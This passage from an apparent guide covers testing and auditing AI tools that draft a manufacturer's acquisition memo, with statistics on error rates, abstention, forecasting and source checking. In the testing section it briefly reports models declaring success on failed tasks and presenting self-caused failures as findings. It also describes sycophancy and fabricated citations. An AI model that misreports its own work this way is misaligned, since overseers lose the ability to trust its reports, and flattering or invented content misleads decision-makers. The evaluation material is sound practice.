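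The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so an ordinary leaderboard would have discouraged its use. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty. A deal team can use the same method by asking for each contract date twice, in separate sessions, and looking up any date that differs.

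Smaller models respond much less sensibly to a stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

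A company therefore cannot assume that an instruction such as "answer only if you are 98% sure" will work as written. It may have no effect, or it may make the tool decline almost everything. Alternatively, separate software can compare the tool's confidence score with the threshold and withhold answers that fall below it. Moon found that, as intended, raising the threshold in this kind of system never increased the number of questions answered. But when Moon set up the confidence scores on one collection of quiz questions and applied them to another, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than the plain instruction to answer or abstain. The manufacturer would so need to set up its scores using contracts and accounts like those in the data room.

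A buyer can also measure how readily a product abstains without being told to. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial document-search assistants with a penalty of 4 points per error, which corresponds to an 80% threshold, and does not tell the products about the penalty. This test is closer to ordinary use, because few people mention a penalty in their questions.

### Why forecasts need a different test

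The memo forecasts a 70% chance that the merger will save more than $30 million a year. On the day of the vote, that forecast is neither true nor false. If the savings fall short, it may still have been a good forecast, because it implied a 30% chance of that result.

The usual test of such forecasts is calibration over many cases. Kalai and colleagues describe a standard version, which the statistician A. P. Dawid set out in 1982 using a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet.

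The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the savings come and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they do not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

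If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, which beats the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A tool that exaggerated and said 90% would also average 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule because stating the true probability always gives the best expected score. It is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers because, as Moon notes, proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores that each apply a single threshold. In effect, the Brier score tests a stated probability against every threshold at once.

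One acquisition produces only one score, and even ten would be weak evidence about the tool. If ten events each had a true chance of 70%, five or fewer would happen about 15% of the time, and the forecasts would score worse than always forecasting 50%. The manufacturer also sees results only for the companies it buys, so it never learns whether a forecast that led it to reject a purchase was right.

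A specification can at least require a forecast that someone could score later. A forecast of saving "more than $30 million a year" needs a date, a baseline and a person to measure it. For example, the financial controller could measure savings in the third full year after the purchase, net of integration costs. The memo should also give a range, because a 30% chance of saving $28 million is very different from a 30% chance of saving nothing.

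The tool should also state how much evidence the number is based on. Evans and colleagues point out that confidently stating an exact probability suggests that new evidence would hardly change it. A 70% estimate based on two loosely similar mergers should not look as solid as one based on 200.

### How a recommendation can mislead without a false sentence

A recommendation combines facts and forecasts with a judgement about what the company should do. Even if every sentence is true, the selection can mislead the board. Suppose a rival's reported revenue was $205 million in 2019, $150 million in 2020 and $210 million in 2025. A memo could correctly report growth of 40% since 2020 or about 2% since 2019. If a tool reports only the 40% figure, checking it against the accounts will not reveal that the tool left out the less favourable comparison.

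Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement highly. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) mentions research published in *Nature* in 2025 that found the tendency can harm science by confirming researchers' biases. A deal team that hopes to buy is likely to reveal that hope in how it words its requests.

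The manufacturer can check for this by giving the tool the same documents about the rival in two separate sessions. In one, the team writes that it is keen to buy, and in the other that it is inclined not to. If the recommendation changes, the team's stated preference influenced it.

Models also seem biased towards particular business strategies. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) tested seven leading models on seven common business questions, running each model 50 times. Each question offered two options, such as whether to centralise authority or not, and whether to compete with rivals or collaborate. On most questions the models clustered on the same side. They strongly favoured offering a distinctive product over competing on low cost, using AI to assist workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term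 performance. Their answers showed real variation only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing business.

Romasanta and colleagues then ran more than 15,000 trials on only GPT-5, varying the wording of the request. On the questions about low cost and replacing workers, no wording reduced the share of biased answers by as much as 2%. On the other five questions, the wording generally changed the answers by 22%, sometimes increasing the bias. Much of this change came from the order of the options. Swapping the two options reduced the biased answer by 19%, though their order has nothing to do with which strategy is better.

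In about 15,000 further trials, also on GPT-5, the researchers described different kinds of organisation, such as a bank, a non-profit and a technology start-up, in varying detail. This context changed the share of biased answers by only 11% on average, and again sometimes increased it. When the model could answer freely, it often recommended pursuing both options at once. The researchers call this the hybrid trap, because a company that tries to be both cheap and distinctive may succeed at neither.

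The researchers suggest that models absorb the positive associations of words such as "collaboration" and "differentiation" from business writing on the internet. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The study also has no correct answers to compare with the models' choices. It treats an even split as neutral, but if one option is better for most companies, a consistent preference would be partly justified. The follow-up trials covered one model, and a short description of a company contains much less information than a data room. The researchers did not follow any real decisions. Their results are good evidence that irrelevant details can affect a recommendation, but weaker evidence that the advice is bad.

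The deal team can easily test whether the order of the options affects the tool's answer by asking it to compare buying the rival with building a factory, then reversing the two. Romasanta and colleagues also advise asking for the strongest case for the option the model tends to reject, and running a separate request for each option. One director mentioned earlier similarly has AI argue against every deal.

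### The requirement for the memo

The manufacturer can now add a requirement for the content of the memo to the one it wrote for the tool.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sources | Give the document, version and page for every factual claim. Where documents disagree, show both figures. Mark anything that comes from outside the data room. |
| Confidence | Separate facts found in signed documents from inferences. For each forecast, give a probability, a range, a date, the person who will measure the result and the number of comparable cases behind it. |
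| Counter-evidence | Give the strongest case against the purchase, at the same length as the case for it. Run the recommendation again with the options reversed and with the opposite preference stated, and report any change. |
| Abstentions | List every question that the tool could not answer with at least 98% confidence, where it searched, and who might know. |
| Assumptions | List each assumption behind the savings and how far the total falls if it is wrong. |

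A tool could avoid almost every error by declining almost every question, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful. The manufacturer therefore also requires the tool to answer at least nine in ten questions in the test on the company's own contracts and accounts, where staff already know the answers.

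## Testing the tool before adopting it

The manufacturer should have staff outside the deal team test the tool on its own contracts and accounts. The test should come before anyone drafts the memo, because a deal team that has spent weeks using a product will not want to hear that it failed. Published benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, can help the company choose which tools to try, but they cannot show how a tool handles the company's own files. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues for this kind of in-house testing, in which an organisation picks tasks its people do regularly, sees how well AI does them, and repeats the exercise as models improve.

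### Building the test

Testing starts with collecting past decisions and the documents behind them. A company that makes one large purchase in ten years has to use other kinds of decision too. The manufacturer, for example, might find the files for a small acquisition in 2016, a new factory in 2021 and a plant closure in 2024, along with several hundred supply contracts and leases. It should add any deals it turned down, if it still has the papers. Staff should leave the drafts, duplicates and bad scans in the folders so that they can test whether the tool picks the wrong version.

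The next step is to test the tool on questions with agreed answers. Two people who know the documents answer each question separately and settle their differences before the tool is given it. It is hard to write questions that have only one right answer. Each of the 927 questions about public company filings in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* test is meant to have a single unambiguous answer. One published question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025, and the agreed answer was no for both years. The model lost marks for answering that Centene had paid rebates on particular state plans in both years but would have owed none as a single group. An executive might well prefer the model's answer. The question should have specified the group as a whole.

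Graders should penalize some mistakes more than others. In the same test, experts marked certain facts as dealbreakers, and an answer that gets one wrong scores zero whatever else it contains. The manufacturer can treat material claims this way. For spreadsheets, graders should check the formulas as well as the totals, as Vals AI does in a separate test of financial models built in Excel. That would expose a formula that double-counts the $5 million from closing a warehouse, even when the total looks reasonable.

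To measure what the tool misses, staff need to know how many things there were to find. Harvey, which sells AI agents for legal work, built a benchmark that includes an acquisition data room with nine planted legal issues and 57 criteria for grading the report. According to ClawdBytes (2026), Harvey counts a task as complete only if the report meets every criterion, because it considers a deal report with eight of ten risks materially incomplete, not 80% useful. The manufacturer can run a similar test by planting change-of-ownership clauses in copies of its own contracts. Even if the tool finds all 60 of 60 planted clauses, it could still miss up to about 5% of similar clauses in other contracts.

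The test also needs questions that the documents do not answer. Staff can create these by removing a document but leaving related material that could suggest an answer, for example by taking out a lease but keeping the emails about its renewal. Without such questions, a tool that always guesses may look as good as one that gives no answer when the documents don't contain it. If the tool invents an answer to 4 of 50 such questions, the rate is 8% in the test, but with so few questions the true rate could be as high as 17%.

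The company should test the whole product, connected to the company's own documents as the deal team will use it, because the same model can do much better or worse with different data. A-Team Insight describes a test by Daloopa, a financial data company, in which three AI agents reached roughly 90% accuracy when they drew on a structured database. For some agents, that was up to 71 percentage points better than with web search alone. Daloopa sells such data, so it has an interest in the result, but it is believable that the database improved accuracy at least somewhat.

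Graders should inspect the work itself and disregard the tool's report of how it went. In Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a test of office tasks that span several applications, one analysis found that GPT-5.4 declared success in 84% of its failures. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Similarly, a deal tool that cannot open the folder of a rival's legal disputes could report that the rival has none.

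### Repeated runs, new wordings and a human comparison

A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so one run is a poor guide. Vals AI runs every model three times and reports the average. Scores also depend on settings, which testers often don't report. One published score for a 2024 version of Claude on a set of difficult science questions was 65%, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings.

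Five runs of each question would be a sensible minimum for the manufacturer. A question that the tool gets right four times out of five is a warning, since the board will see only one memo. Staff should also reword each question, swap the order of any options and vary how keen the request sounds, because wording strongly affected GPT-5's strategic advice in the trials by Romasanta and colleagues. Repeating or rewording questions doesn't increase the sample size, so 60 questions asked five times still count as 60.

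The analysts or outside advisers whom the tool would replace should then answer the same questions, from the same documents, under a realistic deadline. Graders should not know who or what wrote each answer. A tool with a 1% error rate would be worse than company lawyers who make one mistake in a thousand answers, but better than lawyers who make five in a hundred. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from this kind of comparison, in which human evaluators compared AI work on freelance projects with the work of a paid professional.

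### Why back-tests flatter the tool

A back-test runs the tool on the papers from an old decision and compares its forecast with what happened. A correct forecast may come from hindsight rather than skill. For example, the tool might correctly forecast from the file on the 2016 acquisition that the savings would fall short, but its training data includes text written years after 2016, which may include a newspaper article about the disappointing merger. The tool will have no such article to draw on when it forecasts the outcome of the $400 million purchase.

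If a tool already has the outcomes for half of the cases in a back-test and does no better than a coin toss on the rest, it will score 75% in the back-test but 50% on new deals. Instructing it to ignore information about later events doesn't help much, because nobody can verify that it has done so.

Researchers in financial forecasting call this look-ahead bias. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) dealt with it by giving GPT-4o only columns of returns, without company names, and by repeating the analysis on returns from after the model's training data ended. Removing names works less well for an acquisition file, because a product, a town and a revenue figure may be enough to identify the target. Staff can ask the tool to name the companies in an anonymised file and drop every case it identifies, but the tool may still draw on what it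 has read about a firm it can't name.

Cases from after the training cutoff are safer to test on. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe such a check using the video game Slay the Spire. The models' training data included a great deal about the game, so researchers had them play the sequel, released this year, and the top models still did reasonably well. The manufacturer can ask its vendor for the cutoff date and compare the tool's scores on decisions made before and after it. A sharp drop would suggest that the earlier scores came partly from memory.

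The files can also reveal the outcome. The 2016 folder may hold a review written in 2019, or a spreadsheet with a column of actual results. Staff should restore the folder to its state on the day of the decision and switch off web search. The people writing the questions also know the outcome, and will be tempted to ask about the one customer who later left. They can avoid this by using questions that the board raised at the time.

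The company can avoid the problem by having the tool forecast events that have not happened yet, since their outcomes cannot be in its training data. It might record 50 forecasts about next quarter's deliveries, contract renewals and plant output, keep them unchanged, and score them three months later. The scores would show whether the tool's probabilities are roughly calibrated for short-term operations, but that calibration may not carry over to forecasts of savings three years after a merger.

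### How many correct claims are enough

If a tool's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 claims, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a company checks 300 claims and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below about 1%. For a test of n claims with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. One error in the 300 claims raises the limit to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

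An error rate of 1% sounds low, but the acquisition memo contains 120 claims. The table gives the chances for several true error rates.

| True error rate | At least one error in 120 claims | At least one error in 15 material claims | More than two errors in the other 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 45% | 7% | 2% |
| 1% | 70% | 14% | 9% |
| 2% | 91% | 26% | 35% |

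The last column shows a weakness in the manufacturer's 98% threshold for individual claims. A tool that is right 98% of the time makes about two errors in 105 claims on average, but it would exceed the limit of two errors in roughly one memo in three.

The same arithmetic supports the manufacturer's decision to have people check all 15 material claims. For the company to be 95% confident that a memo has less than a 1% chance of containing a false material claim, the tool would have to get about 4,500 test claims right in a row, and few companies could write that many questions.

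These figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice errors cluster. If the tool mistakes a draft of the accounts for the signed version, every figure from that draft may be wrong. Suppose the 300 test claims come from only 20 contracts, and the tool either reads a contract properly or misreads it throughout. The test then contains 20 independent observations, and a perfect score shows only that the tool misreads fewer than about 14% of contracts. Staff should draw the claims from as many documents as they can.

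Clustering also changes the memo's risks. If errors came only in groups of ten, a 1% error rate would give a memo with 120 claims an 11% chance of containing any error, instead of 70%, but a memo with errors would contain at least ten false claims.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If a company tests ten tools that each have a 1% error rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get all 300 claims right by luck. The same problem arises when a vendor adjusts its product and retakes the test until it passes. The company should hold back some questions and use them once, on the tool it has already chosen. The limit also holds only for claims like those in the test, so testing a tool on 300 contract dates would provide no evidence about how well it estimates savings.

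### What current tools score

AI tools find financial facts far better than they build financial models from them. In the June 2026 results of Finance Agent v2, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. The best models scored above 70% on summarising filings and simple calculations. No model scored above 23% on financial modelling or on working out what buyers paid in earlier acquisitions, the two categories closest to what the manufacturer needs for its price. When Vals AI required every part of an answer to be right, every model's score fell below 46%.

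Vendors have released stronger models since June, and models have improved quickly at this kind of work. The Decoder reported a top score of 48.3% on the first version of the test, for OpenAI's o3. By May 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* was 64.4%. Vals AI then replaced that version with one that has harder questions and stricter marking, so a lower score on the new version does not mean that models got worse. On CorpFin, a now-archived Vals AI test of questions about long financial documents, Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.2%.

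The most recent and relevant results come from legal work. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks from Harvey's collection, covering 24 areas of law. A tool gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion and makes no material fabrication, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The table gives results for four of the tools.

| Tool | Criteria met | Material fabrications per task | Tasks fully passed |
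|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

The best tool meets 94% of the criteria but completes only a fifth of the tasks. Its misses presumably cluster in certain tasks, because if they were independent, it would meet all 57 criteria in a task like the data-room example only about 4% of the time. A buyer who looked only at the first column would choose Muse Spark 1.3, which has the highest share of criteria met but also the most fabrications.

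Fabrication, the main worry a few years ago, has become rare in the best legal tools, at about one material case in 33 tasks. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, reported in a study published in 2025 that legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although the companies had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations or free of them. The two studies measure different things, so the figures do not give an exact rate of improvement. A deal team using one of the better tools will now probably encounter more missing points than invented ones.

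Tests on wider professional work had similar results. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including writing short research reports and designing experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received about as much context as a new employee and had one attempt without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its staff. Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now does it well enough for everyday use.

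Newer models have not changed that verdict. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that neither model met the standard for employees, although they lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 expert tasks in 11 fields, including finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, compared with a best score of 12% when the benchmark came out at the start of November. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some work in fields such as biology, and the finance and legal tasks normally give no partial credit.

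The Center for AI Safety tests AI on freelance projects. The share on which AI matched or beat the professional's work has risen from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8% with Fable 5. Many of the projects involve architecture, animation or graphic design, so the scores have little bearing on board papers. But the rapid rise is a reason to distrust any score more than a few months old.

### How well models forecast

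Studies of forecasting have mostly used older models and share prices, which supply thousands of outcomes. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten stocks at a time and asked it to rank them for the following week, as people had done in more than 1,200 online contests. Returns in the sample tended to reverse from week to week. GPT-4o, like the human contestants, tended to rank recent winners higher, and its rankings were negatively related to the following week's returns. The researchers tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and warning the model about the bias, but adding a summary of research on the subject worked best, reducing the bias by about 40%.

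In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model ten years of monthly returns for each of 10,000 randomly chosen cases. It forecast an average return of 2.2% for the next month, and the actual average was 1.15%. It estimated risk better. When asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, it gave ranges that did so 76.9% of the time. Finance chiefs in an earlier survey had done much worse. But a simple rule, using the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns, contained the result 79.0% of the time, which was closer to the target than the model. A company testing a model's forecasts should compare them with a simple rule like this as well as with its staff's forecasts.

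Missing information can also make a forecast too optimistic. Boing Boing's *Harvard* summarises a study by Charles Wang of Harvard Business School, in which ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek assessed about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's, and its errors were 13% larger. When the researchers gave ChatGPT Chinese news, much of it negative, the excess optimism disappeared. The manufacturer should expect the same problem if the rival is a private firm whose troubles only the local press has covered.

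Newer models may have fewer of these biases. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a company blog, reports a comparison of AI agents with professional analysts on six forecast items. The professionals' average error was about 17%, and the agents' errors ranged from 17% to 28%. The agent that wrote the graders' favorite report was not the most factually accurate. None of these studies tested forecasts of merger savings, where outcomes are scarce and partly depend on managers' own efforts.

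### What the scores leave out

Benchmark tasks need an agreed answer, but there is no agreed answer to whether the company should buy its rival. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that most benchmarks have used fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs or writing reports. In these tasks, someone has already decided what the question is and which files matter. Much of the difficulty in the acquisition decision is noticing that the board should also be considering a new factory, or that the finance director doubts the company can absorb another business.

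The documents also differ. Finance Agent v2 uses public filings, which companies prepare for all investors under legal rules. A seller fills a data room hoping for a high price, and may hide an awkward contract among thousands of routine ones or leave it out. A tool that does well on public filings may do worse on a data room, and the planted clauses in the manufacturer's own test reproduce only part of this difficulty.

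A tool's average score is also a poor predictor of how it will perform on a single case. The Harvey tasks include five for each area of law, so a tool that passed all five for acquisitions could still have a failure rate of up to 45% in that area. The leaderboard has no entry for human lawyers, who might also miss one criterion in 57. A tool that scores low under such strict marking can still be useful, since a draft with two gaps can save a lawyer days if the lawyer finds the gaps.

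The manufacturer can use its test to decide which parts of the memo to assign to the tool. If the tool extracts contract terms as reliably as the company's lawyers and finds the planted clauses, it can do the first reading of the data room. If its savings models contain formula errors in one run out of five, an analyst should build them instead. The test can also show whether the tool's recommendation changes when the wording does, but a tool that gives the same recommendation every time may still be wrong.

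## Auditing an output before a decision rests on it

An output audit checks one output, here the acquisition memo, before anyone bases a decision on it. The manufacturer needs one even if the tool did well in its tests, because even a 1% error rate makes at least one false claim likely in a memo this long.

The in-house lawyer and the financial controller will need time to check the memo. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2023 interviews with 27 workers at small firms in Kenya and Nigeria. It found that making a draft defensible enough to send to a client was usually harder than producing the draft with AI.

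### Splitting the memo into claims

The checkers first split the memo into statements that can each be true or false. One sentence often contains several. Suppose the memo reads, "Revenue grew 5% to $210 million in 2025 because the rival won two large customers, whose contracts run until 2029." This sentence contains claims about the revenue, the growth rate, the new customers, when their contracts end and what caused the growth. The cause is the easiest to overlook, because the checkers can confirm both numbers in the accounts without finding out why revenue grew.

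Next, the checkers mark the material claims by asking what the board would do or pay if each were false. They should do this before opening any sources, because people are tempted to call an error minor once they have found it. They should also look for small claims that matter together, such as the end dates of ten modest supply contracts that all expire in the same month.

### Tracing each claim to its source

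For each claim, the checker opens the full cited document, because the excerpt the tool displays may stop just before an exception. The checker confirms that the document exists, that it is the signed version and that the cited page supports the claim. For material claims, the checker should also look for evidence that the seller did not write, such as bank statements or confirmation from a customer. An accountant who does this might discover that the rival booked $12 million of sales early.

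Deloitte Australia failed to properly audit a 2025 report it wrote for the Australian government. The employment department had hired the firm to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. In August 2025 a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed in the report.

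The list of errors appears in correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. It cited an article by Carolyn Adams that apparently does not exist either. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney about conditions on welfare payments, and used it to support a point about software design. Fortune (2025) reported that the original version also contained fabricated quotes attributed to a federal judge.

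In a letter later released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that its team had used AI tools near the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. According to the letter, staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

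Checking the sources would have caught most of these errors. A few minutes with a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books and the wrong title, and comparing the quotes with the court's judgment would have exposed them too. The misuse of Carney's article is harder to catch because someone has to read the article. Software that only confirms that a reference exists would accept the citation once someone corrected the title.

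AI introduced the errors during what Deloitte called publishing tasks, after the analysis was complete. The manufacturer should therefore audit the final text of its memo and recheck any later changes, even ones that look cosmetic.

Deloitte issued a corrected version in September 2025 and said the findings were unaffected. This may be true, since the review mainly compared computer code with law and policy. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations nevertheless wrote that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the analysis, and it asked the firm to repay the final instalment of A$97,587. According to the web page for the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), a further corrected version replaced the September one in February 2026. The September version needed correcting even though Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed the review behind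 it.

When a citation in the memo fails, the checker has to find a document that supports the claim or have the claim removed. Asking the tool for another citation is acceptable only if someone then opens the newly cited document too.

### Recomputing the figures

The financial controller should rebuild each important figure from the source documents in a new spreadsheet, because someone who reads the tool's formula line by line is likely to accept its structure and look only for small mistakes.

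Suppose the controller finds annual savings of $12 million from purchasing, $10 million from head-office costs and $5 million from closing a warehouse, for a total of $27 million, but the memo's total is $32 million. Comparing the two lists shows that the tool counted the warehouse twice, once under property and again under logistics. Each line in the memo looked reasonable, so the controller could find the error only by working out the savings separately. The controller should also check units and periods.

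### Looking for what the memo leaves out

To find omissions, someone has to search the data room without using the memo as a guide. The manufacturer could ask a lawyer who has not read the memo to list every contract that the other party may end if the rival's ownership changes. The manufacturer could then compare that list with the tool's.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many contracts both searches missed. Suppose the tool lists 12 such contracts, the lawyer lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The tool found 8 of the lawyer's 10, or 80%. If it found 80% of all such contracts, there are about 12/0.8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the two searches miss contracts for unrelated reasons. If neither could read a badly scanned contract, the estimate will be too low.

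For each material claim, the checker can also write down what evidence would exist if the claim were false, and then look for it. If the memo describes the largest customer as secure, the checker might search for complaints, late payments, unanswered renewal letters and signs that the customer is talking to other suppliers. Some of this evidence will be outside the data room, in court registers or the local press. Comparing the tool's record of the files it opened with the data room's index could show, for example, that the tool never opened the folder of legal disputes.

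### Deciding how much to check

Suppose fully checking one claim takes $500 of staff time. If the claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the error would cost $20 million, the expected loss is 0.01 × $20 million = $200,000, which is 400 times the cost of the check. The check breaks even when the chance of error is one in 40,000. Checking all 15 material claims would cost $7,500.

By contrast, a minor claim with a 1% chance of an error that costs $2,000 to correct has an expected loss of only $20, so a $500 check seems wasteful, provided that someone has marked the material claims correctly. If more than about one in 400 of the supposedly minor claims could in fact cost $20 million, checking them all is worthwhile.

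Checking all 120 claims would cost $60,000, which is very little compared with a $400 million purchase. The difficulty is usually time, since three hours per claim comes to 360 hours. If the vote is near, the checkers should start with the 15 material claims. They can then check the calculations, claims that cite documents with several versions, and anything from outside the data room.

A random sample takes less time but leaves most errors in place. Suppose six of the 120 claims are false and the checkers draw 30 claims at random. The chance that they miss all six is

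90/120 × 89/119 × 88/118 × 87/117 × 86/116 × 85/115 ≈ 17%,

so they have an 83% chance of catching at least one. They have only a 25% chance of catching a single false claim, because they check only a quarter of the memo. The table shows the chances for two sample sizes.

| False claims in the memo | 30 checked: at least one caught | 30 checked: all caught | 60 checked: at least one caught | 60 checked: all caught |
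|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 1.4% | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 83% | 0.02% | 99% | 1.4% |

Checking a sample of claims therefore works fairly well for finding out that a memo is bad, but poorly for correcting it. Even if all 30 sampled claims are true, the checkers can say with 95% confidence only that the memo contains at most nine false ones. If it contained only one error, they would have to check 114 claims to have a 95% chance of catching it.

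The manufacturer can still check a sample of the minor claims to decide whether to check the rest. The sample should include at least one claim from every source document, because errors cluster by document. If a checker notices that a document is a draft, they can find every figure taken from it.

### What automated checkers add

An automated checker is software that examines every claim in a document. The simplest kind checks that the cited page exists, that the claimed number appears on it and that the file is not a draft. More complex ones use a language model to judge whether the cited passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

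A buyer needs to know what share of false claims a checker catches and what share of true claims it wrongly flags. The first rate is not enough on its own, because software that flagged every sentence would catch every error. If a checker caught 90% of false claims and wrongly flagged 5% of true ones, then in a memo with six false claims and 114 true ones it would on average catch 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 errors and raise 0.05 × 114 = 5.7 false alarms. About half of its 11 flags would be real errors. Investigating all 11 at $500 each would cost about $5,500, far less than checking all 120 claims by hand.

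The checker would have only about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of catching all six errors. About 0.55% of the claims it did not flag would still be false. For an unflagged claim that could cost $20 million, the expected loss would be about $110,000, so a person should check all 15 material claims even if the checker flags none of them.

False alarms matter more as the tool improves. If the memo contained only one false claim, the checker would still raise about six false alarms, and only about 13% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers who have just dismissed five false alarms may not check the sixth flag carefully.

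Different checks of the same system can also give very different results. Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, tested an AI system on questions about company reports and scored its answers in two ways. A strict rule that compared each answer with the agreed correct answer accepted 11% of 145 answers. A language model accepted 30% of a sample of 30. The strict rule probably rejected some correct answers because of their wording, and the language model may have accepted some wrong ones. No independent human reviewer established which score was more accurate.

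### Why a second model may share the mistake

A second checker helps most if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If each independently misses 10% of false claims, only 1% get past both, or an average of 0.06 in a memo with six false claims. But if the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both, or an average of 0.3. Investigating every claim that either one flags could also nearly double the false alarms, to about 11.

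Models often share mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Comparing their answers exposes a mistake only when the answers differ. The three wrong meanings of PGGB differed, so a comparison would have caught them. The seven models that Romasanta and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way, so comparing their answers would have given false reassurance.

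Models also share mistakes when they receive the same material. If the first model took a figure from the draft accounts and the second receives only that page, the second will confirm the figure. The manufacturer should give the second model the claim without its citation and have it search the data room. A model from a different vendor probably helps too, although it may have been trained on much of the same text.

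### Tools built for traceability

Some developers try to make auditing easier by recording the source of every fact. Lunyakin's *Auditable by Construction* proposes such a design for corporate finance. The design is built on an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the ways they can be related. For instance, a company files reports, and a report has pages.

The system stores documents as a network that follows this list. When someone asks a question, it starts from the companies, periods and financial terms in the question and follows links to possible evidence. It logs where it started, which links it followed, and which candidates it rejected and why, so a checker can see what the system considered as well as what it cited. Each piece of evidence it selects can be traced to a page, a filing and a company.

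Lunyakin compared this design with simpler methods on 145 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of questions about company reports. All the methods used the same small language model. With no documents, the model answered 4.1% of questions correctly by the strict rule. It answered 11.0% correctly with the ontology-based design and 11.7% with ordinary keyword search, a difference of one question.

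The new design cited sources better than keyword search, scoring 0.515 against 0.463 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines how many of the cited sources were right with how many of the right sources were cited. Keyword search took 16.8% of its evidence from the wrong company, while the new design took none. But a simpler network without the ontology also took none, because both networks had a rule against crossing from one company to another. For questions about a particular period, keyword search took 23.0% of its evidence from the wrong period and the new design took 20.5%, which would still worry a buyer reading a rival's accounts.

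The low accuracy partly reflects the small model and strict scoring, and is weak evidence of what leading products can do. The test was also easier than a real data room, because every method searched only 189 passages that researchers had already extracted. The test left out the design's steps for human review. Lunyakin, who designed the system, reports that it did not improve accuracy and argues that its value is its auditability.

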